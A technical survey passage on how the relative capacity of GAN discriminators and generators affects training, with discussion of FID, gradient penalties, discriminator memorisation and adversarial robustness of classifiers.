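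A network with 8 channels can represent the remaining difference between real and generated images, because the auxiliary discriminator had 8 channels and did so. The original discriminator, which was the same size, could therefore have detected the difference with other weights, but training failed to find them. Adlam and colleagues attribute this failure to an interaction between capacity and optimisation. The support-size theorem describes a worse situation, in which no setting of the weights would detect the difference.

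Suppose, for simplicity, that images differ only in brightness and sharpness, and that real images average 1 on both while generated images average 0 on both. A discriminator that scores only brightness measures a divergence of 1, and its gradient makes the generator's images brighter. Once their average brightness reaches 1, the measured divergence is 0, but sharpness hasn't changed, so a held-out discriminator that scores sharpness still measures a divergence of 1.

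The original discriminator can then learn to score sharpness, and the generator adjusts to that as well, while nothing holds brightness at the right value. If brightness drifts back to 0, the images are as far from the real ones as before, only in a different feature. The held-out discriminator avoids this problem because the generator never adjusts to it, so it can settle on whichever feature is wrong at the time. A larger original discriminator can track both features at once, which leaves the generator fewer ways to raise its score without improving. This is only a plausible mechanism, since Adlam and colleagues did not identify the features involved.

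The pattern resembles over-optimisation of a reward model, with the original discriminator providing the proxy, but here the held-out measurement stays flat instead of getting worse.

The held-out divergences generally fell as the original discriminator gained channels, so the generator was improving. The result also held for evaluators fixed at 64 channels. This check was needed because an auxiliary discriminator with the original's architecture grows along with it, so a fall in its measurement could reflect the change of evaluator rather than a better generator.

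Larger discriminators still evaluated new images poorly. On CIFAR-10, the original discriminator scored test images no better than chance, and the gap between its results on training and test images appeared to widen as it grew. Adlam and colleagues find it puzzling that a generator can learn anything from such a discriminator. Perhaps a long series of briefly useful judgments is enough, even if none of them generalises.

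They had also expected a generator with a lot of capacity relative to its discriminator to memorise training images. To check, they trained the GAN on half of the data and compared the finished generator with each half. It was about equally far from both, so they found no sign of memorisation.

This short workshop paper presents its results mainly as plots. It concludes that the discriminator's "relative" capacity matters, but it tests only one generator size, so its results cannot separate relative from absolute capacity. A discriminator with 256 channels might help because it is large compared with the generator or simply because it is large.

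### Making the generator deeper

Biau, Sangnier and Tanielian (2021), in *Some Theoretical Insights into Wasserstein GANs*, trained generators and discriminators of 2, 3, 5 or 7 layers in all 16 combinations, with 20 units in every hidden layer. The target was a mixture of one, four or nine Gaussian clusters in the plane, so they could closely approximate the true Wasserstein distance. They also measured recall, roughly the share of the real distribution that generated samples cover. A generator that misses three of nine equal clusters has a recall of at most about two thirds, however good its samples from the other six.

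Deepening only the discriminator improved both recall and Wasserstein distance, while deepening only the generator tended to make both worse. On data with nine clusters, a seven-layer generator with a three-layer discriminator did visibly worse than a three-layer generator with a seven-layer discriminator. The same pattern appeared on two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, where deep generators with shallow discriminators gave the worst results.

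It may seem odd that a more capable generator should do worse. Biau and colleagues explain it by splitting the final error into three parts:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_{\text{gen}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{optim}} + \varepsilon_{\text{estim}}$$

The approximation error is the distance that remains even with the best generator of the given architecture. The optimisation error is the extra distance caused by training against a limited discriminator instead of the true Wasserstein distance. The estimation error comes from having only a finite sample of real data. A deeper generator lowers the approximation error because it can produce more distributions, but the discriminator then has more distributions to tell apart, which raises the optimisation error. In these experiments the increase seems to have outweighed the reduction.

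A larger discriminator also has a drawback. Biau and colleagues bound the last two errors together by 2T + 2S. T is the largest amount by which the discriminators can understate the Wasserstein distance for any distribution the generator can produce. S is the distance they measure between the training sample and the distribution it came from. A larger discriminator reduces T but tends to increase S because it can pick up accidental features of the sample. With 5,000 training points, deeper discriminators still helped, so T was probably the larger term.

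The networks were tiny. For two-dimensional data, a two-layer discriminator of this kind has 81 parameters and a seven-layer one has about 2,200. Deep, narrow generators can also be hard to train for reasons unrelated to the discriminator, and the experiment does not rule this out. Still, it is direct evidence that enlarging the network under evaluation without changing the evaluator can make the result worse.

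### FID and larger image generators

Most work on large GANs uses the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, which Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017. To calculate it, researchers pass real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier that someone has already trained, and record the features it computes just before it chooses a class. They then compare the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of those features for the two sets of images:

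$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}} \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_{\text{real}} + \Sigma_{\text{gen}} - 2\left(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{gen}}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and a score of zero indicates that the real and generated images have the same feature means and covariances. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 5 in both sets but a standard deviation of 2 for real images and 1 for generated ones, the FID is 1, entirely because the generated images vary less. If the standard deviations match and the means differ by 1, the FID is also 1. A single FID score therefore doesn't distinguish between a generator whose images lack variety and one whose images look wrong.

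In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) trained GANs at four sizes on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In their design, GAT, the generator and discriminator are both transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Enlarging both networks together lowered FID after 20 passes through the data, from 15.24 for the smallest pair to 4.02 for the largest. The largest pair reached 2.18 after 60 passes.

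They also enlarged each network separately. Training stayed stable and FID improved either way, but the gain from enlarging the discriminator was "notably larger". They attribute this to better feedback helping the generator more than extra capacity of its own. This is the most direct evidence that extra capacity helps more in the evaluator than in the system it evaluates. However, they only plot the scores from this comparison, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

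Other results in the paper show that an experiment on size can mislead if the learning rate isn't adjusted for width. If a layer has C inputs of typical size 1, one training step changes its output by an amount proportional to the learning rate times C. Doubling the width therefore doubles the change unless the learning rate is halved. Hyun and colleagues reduce the learning rate in this way as their networks get wider. When they trained the second-smallest pair at the smallest pair's learning rate, its FID was 56.72 instead of 15.61. The smallest pair scored 22.08, so without the adjustment larger networks would have looked much worse. (These three scores use 5,000 images each, which gives higher values than the usual 50,000.) Adlam and colleagues used a single learning rate for discriminators of every width, which may have understated the benefit of the widest ones.

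A discriminator's learned features can also matter more than its size. GAT trains the discriminator's internal features to resemble those of DINOv2, a frozen, separately trained vision model. With this training, the smallest pair reached an FID of 30.09 after ten passes through the data. Without it, the second-smallest pair reached a worse 35.67, although its discriminator was more than twice as large and its generator four times as large. Runs of the smallest pair with different random seeds ranged from about 29 to 31, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

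FID may overstate the benefit of a discriminator that uses DINOv2 features. Hyun and colleagues themselves warn, in discussing an earlier GAN, that discriminators pretrained on ImageNet lower FID by more than they improve the images. FID uses different features from DINOv2's, but the two sets may overlap.

### A discriminator one tenth the size of its generator

*Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, May 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tests whether a discriminator has to grow with its generator. It introduces a design called CAT, in which the discriminator separately judges four versions of each image at different resolutions. An additional loss pulls the generator's intermediate images towards its final one, so that all four are versions of the same picture. The group used the same 96-million-parameter discriminator for generators of three sizes.

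The table combines results from the two papers. All the scores come after 20 passes through the data.

| Model | Generator parameters | Discriminator parameters | Capacity ratio | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-S | 29 million | 39 million | 1.34 | 15.24 |
| GAT-B | 117 million | 105 million | 0.90 | 9.53 |
| GAT-L | 409 million | 323 million | 0.79 | 4.60 |
| GAT-XL | 602 million | 468 million | 0.78 | 4.02 |
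| CAT-B | 133 million | 96 million | 0.72 | 4.06 |
| CAT-M | 261 million | 96 million | 0.37 | 3.00 |
| CAT-H | 960 million | 96 million | 0.10 | 2.55 |

The only pair whose discriminator was larger than its generator has the worst score, but it is also the smallest pair overall, so the result doesn't mean that large discriminators are harmful. It does show that the capacity ratio alone is a poor predictor of quality. With longer training, CAT-H reached an FID of 1.56, the best among the GANs and other single-step image generators that Hyun and colleagues list. Its discriminator used about a fifth as much computation per image as its generator, so it was the smaller network in that respect too.

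This is nearly a counterexample to the rule that overseers must be larger. The generator trained on feedback from a discriminator a tenth of its size, and its FID, which was not used as a training signal, kept improving. However, the discriminator had a large supply of real images to compare with the generated ones, and its training drew on DINOv2's features. Overseers often lack these advantages. FID is also a limited check because it compares only means and covariances, and the paper does not report a test with held-out discriminators like those of Adlam and colleagues.

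A larger discriminator still helped. With the 261-million-parameter generator, doubling the discriminator's depth from 12 to 24 layers lowered FID from 5.11 to 4.28 after 12 passes through the data, a reduction of 16%. With the smaller discriminator, doubling the generator's depth lowered FID from 4.06 to 3.00 after 20 passes, a reduction of 26%. These comparisons started from different generator-discriminator pairs and used different amounts of training, so they don't show which network matters more in CAT. The evidence for the earlier finding that the discriminator matters more therefore comes mainly from the plotted GAT results and from much smaller networks.

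In one case, the generator did much worse when the discriminator had more information. Hyun and colleagues let the discriminator compare all four resolutions with each other and removed the loss that kept them consistent. They suspect that the discriminator relied on whether the four versions matched instead of whether each looked real.

### Dividing a fixed number of filters

In all of these experiments, enlarging one network also enlarged the whole system, but a developer with a fixed budget has to take capacity from one network to give it to the other. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021) come closest to testing this trade-off in *A Spin Glass Model for the Loss Surfaces of Generative Adversarial Networks*. A spin glass is a model of a disordered magnet whose energy is a random function of very many variables. The paper represents a GAN as two interacting spin glasses and calculates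 how low each network's loss can go as the discriminator's share of the variables changes. The model predicts that the discriminator's lowest loss stays about the same over a broad range of shares around one half, and that the share doesn't affect the generator's lowest loss at all.

To compare the model with real networks, Baskerville and colleagues trained DCGANs on CIFAR-10. Each network had a parameter that set how many filters it had, and the two parameters always added up to 128. Here too, results were about the same across a broad range of splits around one half. The discriminator's loss got worse when nearly all the filters were in the generator. Contrary to the model, the generator's loss also got worse when nearly all the filters were in the discriminator.

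The equal split was not a sharp optimum, and a broad range of good splits could include networks of quite different sizes. If the width of every layer is proportional to the number of filters, the number of weights grows with the square of that number, so a discriminator with 60% of the filters has more than twice as many weights as the generator. Under the same scaling, the total number of weights varies even when the filters sum to 128, and a split of 112 to 16 has about 56% more weights than an equal split.

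The choice of measure is a more serious problem. Baskerville and colleagues recorded the lowest loss that each network reached, but a generator's loss depends on the discriminator that scores it. A generator trained against a strong discriminator may have a higher loss than one trained against a weak discriminator, even if its images are better, because the strong discriminator detects more of its mistakes. Adlam and colleagues used held-out discriminators to show that a generator can also reach a very low loss without improving. The DCGAN results are therefore better evidence of how evenly matched the networks were than of which split produces the best images.

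### Why the results differ

Even with a perfect measure, enlarging the discriminator could help a lot while the best split of a fixed total capacity stayed close to equal. Suppose, for illustration, that the error is 2/d + 1/g, where d and g are the sizes of the discriminator and the generator. If both sizes are 1, the error is 3. Doubling the discriminator lowers it to 2, while doubling the generator lowers it only to 2.5, so the discriminator is the better place to add capacity. But if d and g must add up to 2, the best split gives the discriminator only about 59% of the total. The error is then 2.91, just 3% lower than with an equal split, because shrinking the generator makes it worse and cancels most of the benefit.

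The amount of compute a parameter requires also depends on which network it is in. Hyun and colleagues report that most of GAT's training compute goes to the discriminator, which has to process both real and generated images and carry out extra calculations that keep training stable. A developer who mainly wants to reduce training compute may therefore want a smaller discriminator than one who is limiting the total number of parameters. After training, only the generator is needed to make images, so a developer who expects to generate billions of them may prefer to keep the generator small.

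Two of the transformer GANs, GAT-XL and CAT-H, have almost the same total size, at 1,070 million and 1,056 million parameters. CAT-H has the better FID, with 91% of its parameters in the generator. But the two designs also differ in how the discriminator judges images and in what the generator's loss includes, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of splitting parameters differently between generator and discriminator.

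The findings on larger generators are harder to reconcile. In the experiments of Biau and colleagues, a deeper generator made results worse, while in both transformer designs a larger one helped. Their division of the error into three parts suggests a reason. Even a small generator can approximate nine clusters in a plane, so a deeper one has little approximation error left to remove and mostly gains new ways to exploit the discriminator. ImageNet is far more complicated, and a small generator can't reproduce it well whatever feedback it gets. A larger generator's reduction in approximation error can therefore easily outweigh the harm from this exploitation.

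The choice of measure may also contribute. Recall falls whenever a generator covers less of the real distribution, but FID can still improve if the remaining images look more realistic. A better FID for a larger generator therefore does not rule out a loss of variety. The birthday test does not check realism, so a generator could pass it by producing many different images that look nothing like real ones.

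None of these studies both varied the capacity ratio with training compute held fixed and checked the generators using a measure of variety and held-out discriminators. Hyun and colleagues write that limited compute kept their study of discriminator size small, and they leave the balance between the two networks to future work.

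## Can a discriminator be too strong?

In most of those experiments a larger discriminator produced a better generator, yet GAN practitioners often warn against letting the discriminator become too much stronger than the generator. Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022) write in *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* that convergence "requires a careful balancing of the two competing networks". A discriminator can be stronger because it has more parameters, receives more or larger updates, or changes its output more abruptly between real and generated samples. Only an argument about parameters would count against a large evaluator, and much of the evidence for balance concerns something else.

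### When a near-perfect discriminator is flat

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) makes the best-known argument for balance between generator and discriminator. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 outputs but can vary them in at most 100 independent directions, so its images lie on surfaces of at most 100 dimensions. Real images probably lie near a low-dimensional surface too, and two such surfaces rarely coincide over any sizeable area, just as two curves drawn at random in a plane cross only at isolated points. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, in this situation, there is a discriminator that outputs exactly 1 on almost all real images and exactly 0 on almost all generated ones. For almost all images of both kinds, sufficiently small changes to the image leave this discriminator's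 output unchanged.

Flatness is a problem because the generator learns from the discriminator's slope. Under the original loss, the chain rule gives the gradient for one generated sample as

$$\nabla_\theta \log(1 - D(G(z))) = -\,\frac{J^{\top}\,\nabla_x D(G(z))}{1 - D(G(z))}$$

where θ stands for the generator's parameters and J is the matrix of derivatives of the generated image with respect to them. Suppose that a trained discriminator's output and slope are both within ε of the perfect discriminator's. On generated samples the perfect output and slope are both 0, so the trained slope is below ε and the denominator is above 1 − ε. If the root-mean-square size of J is at most M, then

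$$\left\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))] \right\rVert < M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With M = 1, an ε of 0.1 allows a gradient of up to 0.11, while an ε of 0.001 allows only about 0.001.

To see whether this happens in practice, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, which produced good samples. After 4,000 updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) calls this a dilemma, because a poor discriminator gives inaccurate feedback and a very good one almost stops the generator from learning.

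The bound does not include the number of parameters, and a discriminator can become too sharp without gaining parameters. Suppose the only real data point is 0, the only generated point is 1, and the discriminator is D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(s(x − 0.5))), where the single parameter s sets its steepness. The table gives the slope at the generated point under the original loss and under the modified loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for practical use.

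| Steepness s | D at the generated point | Slope, original loss | Slope, modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.067 | 9.93 |
| 40 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000008 | 40 |

All three discriminators classify both points correctly. Under the original loss, raising s from 2 to 40 reduces the slope by a factor of about 6.5 million.

### What a different loss can fix

The modified loss, called non-saturating, has the generator minimise −log D(G(z)) instead of log(1 − D(G(z))). Goodfellow explains that its sole purpose is to give each network a strong gradient when it is losing. In his 2016 tutorial he concluded that nobody had compellingly shown that balancing the two networks was desirable or feasible. He thought the discriminator could safely overpower the generator, because it estimates the density ratio correctly only when it is optimal. If the generator's gradient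 vanished, he recommended changing the loss. If the gradient grew too large, he recommended training the discriminator to output 0.9 rather than 1 on real data. He acknowledged that extra discriminator updates, which this view seems to favour, usually brought no clear improvement.

The two-point example shows that his remedy works when the discriminator still ranks nearer points higher. If the generated point moves from 1 to 0.9, the steepest discriminator's output rises about 55-fold, from 0.000000002 to 0.00000011. The original loss is practically zero for both points, but the non-saturating loss is 20 for the farther point and 16 for the nearer one. If the discriminator output exactly 0 at both points, it would not rank them, and changing the generator's loss could not recover the direction in which to move the point.

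When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their frozen-generator test with the non-saturating loss, gradients grew instead of vanishing, so their trained discriminators were not completely flat. But the gradients also became noisier, and the resulting updates made the samples markedly worse. They attribute the noise to the form of the update, which divides the discriminator's slope by its output. When both should be zero, the update is one small error divided by another. If the errors are independent Gaussian noise, the ratio has infinite variance. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but the experiment supports the general point that a large gradient need not be useful.

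They also calculated what the non-saturating loss optimises when the distributions do overlap and the discriminator is optimal. The generator then follows the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{gen}}, p_{\text{data}})$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and JS the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In this direction, KL heavily penalises unrealistic samples but hardly penalises missing modes. The JS term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the distributions apart. Arjovsky and Bottou take this to explain why GANs produce realistic images with too little variety. Goodfellow had already given reasons to doubt that the choice of divergence is responsible. GANs trained to approximate other divergences also drop modes, and a generator that minimised this KL divergence would cover as many modes as its capacity allowed, whereas real GANs often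 cover fewer.

Another of Arjovsky and Bottou's remedies is to add random noise to both real and generated samples so that their distributions overlap. In the two-point example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ turns each point into a bell curve, and the best discriminator follows from the ratio of the two densities:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2} + e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(x-0.5)/\sigma^2}}$$

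This is the discriminator in the table with s = 1/σ², so noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 makes a steepness of about 10 optimal. Because the noise changes the task and not the network's capacity, even a discriminator of unlimited size would do no better by being steeper.

The Wasserstein loss limits the slope directly. In the two-point example, the best 1-Lipschitz discriminator scores a point x on the positive side as −x, which gives the generator a slope of 1 however far it is from the data.

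### Cycling with one parameter on each side

Even with a gradient of the right size, training can fail to converge if both networks keep changing. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies this in the Dirac-GAN, where each network has one parameter. All the real data sit at 0, and the generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator gives a point x the score ψx. In the paper's convention, a higher score marks a point as more likely to be generated.

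In the simplest version, the generator tries to lower the product ψθ and the discriminator tries to raise it. The derivative of ψθ is ψ with respect to θ and θ with respect to ψ, so simultaneous updates with learning rate h are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - h\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi + h\theta$$

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator is flat. The table shows six updates starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, with h = 0.5. The last two columns show the results with a penalty on the discriminator's slope.

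| Update | θ, no penalty | ψ, no penalty | θ, penalty | ψ, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −1.19 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 6 | −1.83 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Without the penalty, the generator passes the correct answer between updates 3 and 4. By then the discriminator's slope is close to its steepest, so the generator overshoots. The slope begins to fall only after the generator has passed the correct answer. The same thing then happens in the other direction. Expanding the squares shows that each update multiplies θ² + ψ² by 1 + h², or 1.25 here, so the pair spirals outwards. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but cannot reverse it. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant and the pair circles for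 ever.

Taking turns does not solve the problem either. If the discriminator makes n updates for each generator update, the pair keeps cycling while h√n is below 2 and diverges above that. With h = 0.5, training diverges when the discriminator makes more than 16 updates per turn. The discriminator is too strong here in that it learns too fast, though both sides still have only one parameter. Extra capacity would make little difference, because Mescheder and colleagues show that linear discriminators are already as powerful as any function for this problem.

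The penalty subtracts (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective, which changes its update to ψ ← ψ + h(θ − γψ). The extra term pulls the slope towards zero, as friction slows a swinging pendulum. The table uses γ = 2, the critical strength for this loss. With a weaker penalty, the pair still converges if the learning rate is small enough, but it circles on the way in. A stronger penalty prevents circling but slows the final approach.

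Durr and colleagues found the same three regimes in a larger model, where 2,000 particles representing the generator's outputs had to cover eight clusters arranged in a circle. Penalties of intermediate strength worked best. The researchers also varied how strongly each particle's movement affected the others, while keeping the discriminator's design and the starting positions the same. Independent particles spread over all eight clusters, but coupled ones moved from cluster to cluster as a group. Mode collapse can therefore depend on how the generator responds to feedback, even when the discriminator stays the same size.

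The Wasserstein loss does not reliably prevent cycling. A Wasserstein GAN converges if its discriminator is trained to its optimum before every generator update, but in the Dirac-GAN that optimum jumps from a slope of −1 to a slope of 1 as the generator crosses zero. A fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update cannot track this jump. WGAN-GP, a popular variant that penalises slopes that differ from 1, also fails on the Dirac-GAN because it encourages a slope of 1 even when the generator is already correct. Mescheder and colleagues note that WGAN-GP has nevertheless worked well in practice.

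For ordinary networks they recommend R1, a penalty on the discriminator's squared slope averaged over real data:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\lVert \nabla_x D(x) \rVert^2\right]$$

A companion penalty, R2, uses generated samples instead. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough. The proof assumes, among other things, that the discriminator can detect any departure of the generator from the data, so the guarantee depends on the discriminator having enough capacity. R1 also made it possible to train on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, where unpenalised training quickly collapsed.

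### Discriminators that memorise their data

The discriminator's size matters more directly when it has few real images to learn from. BigGAN, which Andrew Brock, Jeff Donahue and Karen Simonyan introduced in 2018, was trained at a much larger scale than earlier image GANs. Its results improved for a long time during training and then suddenly collapsed, so they used versions saved before the collapse. By then, the discriminator was already classifying over 98% of training images correctly but only 50% to 55% of held-out ones, about the same as guessing. Because it had memorised training images before the collapse, memorisation alone cannot explain when the collapse came.

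*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) analyses why such memorisation happens. A finite set of real images and a finite set of generated ones almost certainly have no image in common, even if the generator is perfect. A large enough discriminator can therefore separate the two sets completely by memorising them, although the correct output for a perfect generator is 1/2 everywhere. Ignoring constant factors, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of as many parameters as there are numbers in all the images combined. For 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images and as many generated ones, that is about 307 million. Deeper networks may need far fewer, so memorisation is within reach of discriminators of ordinary size.

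A memorising discriminator also becomes steep. If its outputs for a real image x and a generated image y differ by at least ε, its slope somewhere between them is at least ε divided by the distance from x to y. For ε = 0.2, the slope is at least 20 at a distance of 0.01 and at least 200 at 0.001. In a batch of 100 generated images, a single slope of 200 would outweigh 99 slopes of 1 and could pull many samples towards the same training image. Thanh-Tung and colleagues argue that this is one way mode collapse arises. They propose penalising the slope along the path between real and generated images, where the steep part lies, not only at the images themselves.

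In their experiment with two Gaussian distributions, the discriminator overfitted even when it had more samples. But on photographs, the amount of data makes a large difference. In *Improving GANs with A Dynamic Discriminator*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, on 100, 2,000 or 140,000 images (70,000 photographs and their mirror images). They left the generator unchanged and tried discriminators of different widths, some fixed and some changing steadily during training. They call the changing version DynamicD. The table gives the resulting FIDs, where lower is better.

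| Discriminator width | 100 images | 2,000 images | 140,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full throughout | 179.21 | 78.82 | 3.75 |
| Half throughout | 137.31 | 63.36 | 4.73 |
| Half, growing to full | 181.03 | 63.16 | 3.53 |
| Full, shrinking to half | 50.37 | 23.47 | 3.74 |

At constant width, the larger discriminator did better with ample data and worse with scarce data. This is the clearest evidence in the GAN literature discussed here that a discriminator can have too many parameters. Yang and colleagues suggest that growing the discriminator helps with ample data because telling real images from generated ones gets harder as the generator improves. For scarce data, they cite a 2020 finding by Tero Karras and colleagues that a discriminator comes closer to memorising all of its limited data the longer it trains.

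Size alone cannot explain the scores for shrinking discriminators. With 2,000 images, a discriminator that shrank from full to half width scored 23.47, while one that was half as wide from the start scored 63.36, although the shrinking one was larger for almost the whole run. Yang and colleagues shrink the network by choosing a random subset of filters at each step, so the generator trains against a slightly different discriminator each time. This randomness makes it harder for any one set of filters to memorise the images, and probably accounts for much of the gain.

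Data augmentation, which randomly alters the images that the discriminator receives, also reduces memorisation without removing parameters. Yang and colleagues report that it works very well when data is scarce, but helps little or even hurts when data is ample. Combining it with DynamicD improved results further.

### Controlling sharpness and speed in newer GANs

More recent designs keep large discriminators but control how they behave. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R3GAN, which scores each generated image relative to a real one. Under the standard loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past a single boundary between real and fake. Comparing them with individual real images prevents this. R3GAN also applies the R1 and R2 gradient penalties.

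Huang and colleagues tested the parts of this loss on images with 1,000 equally common modes. With both penalties, the generator covered all 1,000 modes under the relative loss and 693 under the standard loss. With R1 alone, training diverged under either loss, and varying the penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 did not prevent this for the relative loss. The discriminator's slope on generated images exploded each time. Early in training these images are far from the real ones, so a sufficiently powerful discriminator can satisfy R1 by being flat around real images but steep elsewhere. Capacity contributes to this failure, but adding R2 prevented it without making the discriminator smaller.

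R3GAN's image quality came more from its modern architecture than from its well-behaved loss. Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's many special features, which raised its FID on faces from 7.52 to 12.46, and then rebuilt it in stages. The new loss lowered FID to 11.65, and the more modern architecture lowered it to 7.05. The finished networks in this comparison had about 23 million parameters each, slightly fewer than the StyleGAN2 networks they replaced. The loss may have contributed more than its direct gain, because its stability made the architectural changes possible.

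GAT, the transformer GAN that Hyun and colleagues scaled to more than a billion parameters in 2026, uses R3GAN's loss with approximate versions of the two penalties. It estimates the slope by comparing the discriminator's scores for an image before and after adding slight noise. Wider networks use a lower learning rate, so the largest generator-discriminator pair, three times as wide as the smallest, trains at a third of the smallest pair's rate. Too high a rate badly hurt the second-smallest pair, but halving the correct rate for the smallest pair did much less harm, raising its FID from 22.08 to 26.41. Hyun and colleagues changed the rate for both networks at once, so the discriminator may not have been solely responsible.

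These comparisons suggest that a discriminator's size usually matters less than its learning rate and penalty. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a full-width discriminator raised FID relative to a half-width one by 31% with 100 images and by 24% with 2,000, but lowered it by 21% with 140,000. Too high a learning rate or the wrong penalty could make a run fail completely. The experiments use different datasets and designs, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they give little support to a general rule that discriminators should be small.

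### Giving no signal and being fooled

A generator can stop improving because its discriminator gives no useful signal or because the generator has fooled it. The two failures may look the same from the generator's output alone, and a held-out discriminator would find faults in either case. The original discriminator's performance on the same samples distinguishes them. If it confidently identifies the samples as generated, the generator lacks a useful gradient. If it does no better than chance while the held-out discriminator succeeds, the generator has fooled it, as happened to the 8-channel discriminators in the experiments by Adlam and colleagues.

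A larger discriminator is harder to fool if it can track more of the differences between real and generated samples at once. But it won't restore a vanished gradient, and may make that problem worse if it becomes even more confident. A different loss, added noise or a slope penalty is more likely to restore the gradient.

Memorisation is harder to classify as strength or weakness because the discriminator judges its training images correctly but fails on new ones. Testing it on held-out real images exposes the problem. If it cannot tell them from generated images, its high training accuracy is little evidence of the generator's quality, and more real data or augmentation is a better response than more parameters.

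An accurate discriminator whose output is too flat for the generator to learn from can still reject bad samples. A discriminator that has been fooled is unreliable for both training and filtering, and the failure can't be detected from its scores alone.

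## Do larger models become harder to fool?

Adversarial examples give a cleaner test than GANs of how an evaluator's size affects its performance, because the experimenters already know the correct label of every input. Here the evaluator is a classifier, and experimenters usually report its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still labels correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10, the standard test lets the attacker shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

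### Why resisting attack takes more capacity

Mądry and colleagues gave a geometric reason to expect a network's size to matter for robustness. An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the correct side of a boundary. A robust one has to keep a small box around each image entirely on the correct side, since the attacker can move the image anywhere inside that box. A simple boundary that separates the images may cut through many of the boxes, so the robust boundary has to bend more, which takes a network with more capacity to represent.

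Mądry and colleagues tested whether larger networks are harder to fool by training them on handwritten digits, starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks could learn to classify ordinary digits accurately, but when trained against a strong attack, they gave every image the same label. No small change to an image could alter that label, but it was right only about 10% of the time. Larger networks did not have this problem, and their loss under attack kept falling as they grew.

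On CIFAR-10, a wide network's accuracy on unaltered images was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under attack. The strength of the attack used in training also mattered. When large changes to the images were allowed, networks trained against a weak one-step attack learned to recognise only the narrow range of examples it produced, and had no resistance to a stronger attack, whatever their size.

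*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes that greater capacity makes networks more robust. In its experiments, wider networks were better at resisting attacks transferred from other networks but more vulnerable to a stronger attack aimed directly at them. When a gain disappears under a stronger attack, it arose because the first attack was weak. Later studies of image classifiers therefore mostly use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which makes their results easier to compare.

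### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that under certain conditions a small network cannot be robust, however its developers train it. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. A robust network has a small L. For n training examples of d numbers each and a network with p parameters, the law is

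$$L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here σ² is the noise level, the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs cannot explain, and ε is how far the network's mean squared training error falls below σ². The law therefore applies only to networks that fit some of the noise in their training labels. The symbol ≳ means that the inequality holds up to constants and logarithmic factors.

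The proof counts functions, much as Arora and colleagues' theorem on limited variety counts discriminators. Suppose that the labels are random, +1 or −1, and take a single function f, chosen before anyone draws the data. The key assumption, isoperimetry, is that a smooth function of high-dimensional data rarely strays far from its average:

$$\Pr\left[\,|f(x) - \text{average}| \ge t\,\right] \le 2e^{-dt^2/2cL^2}$$

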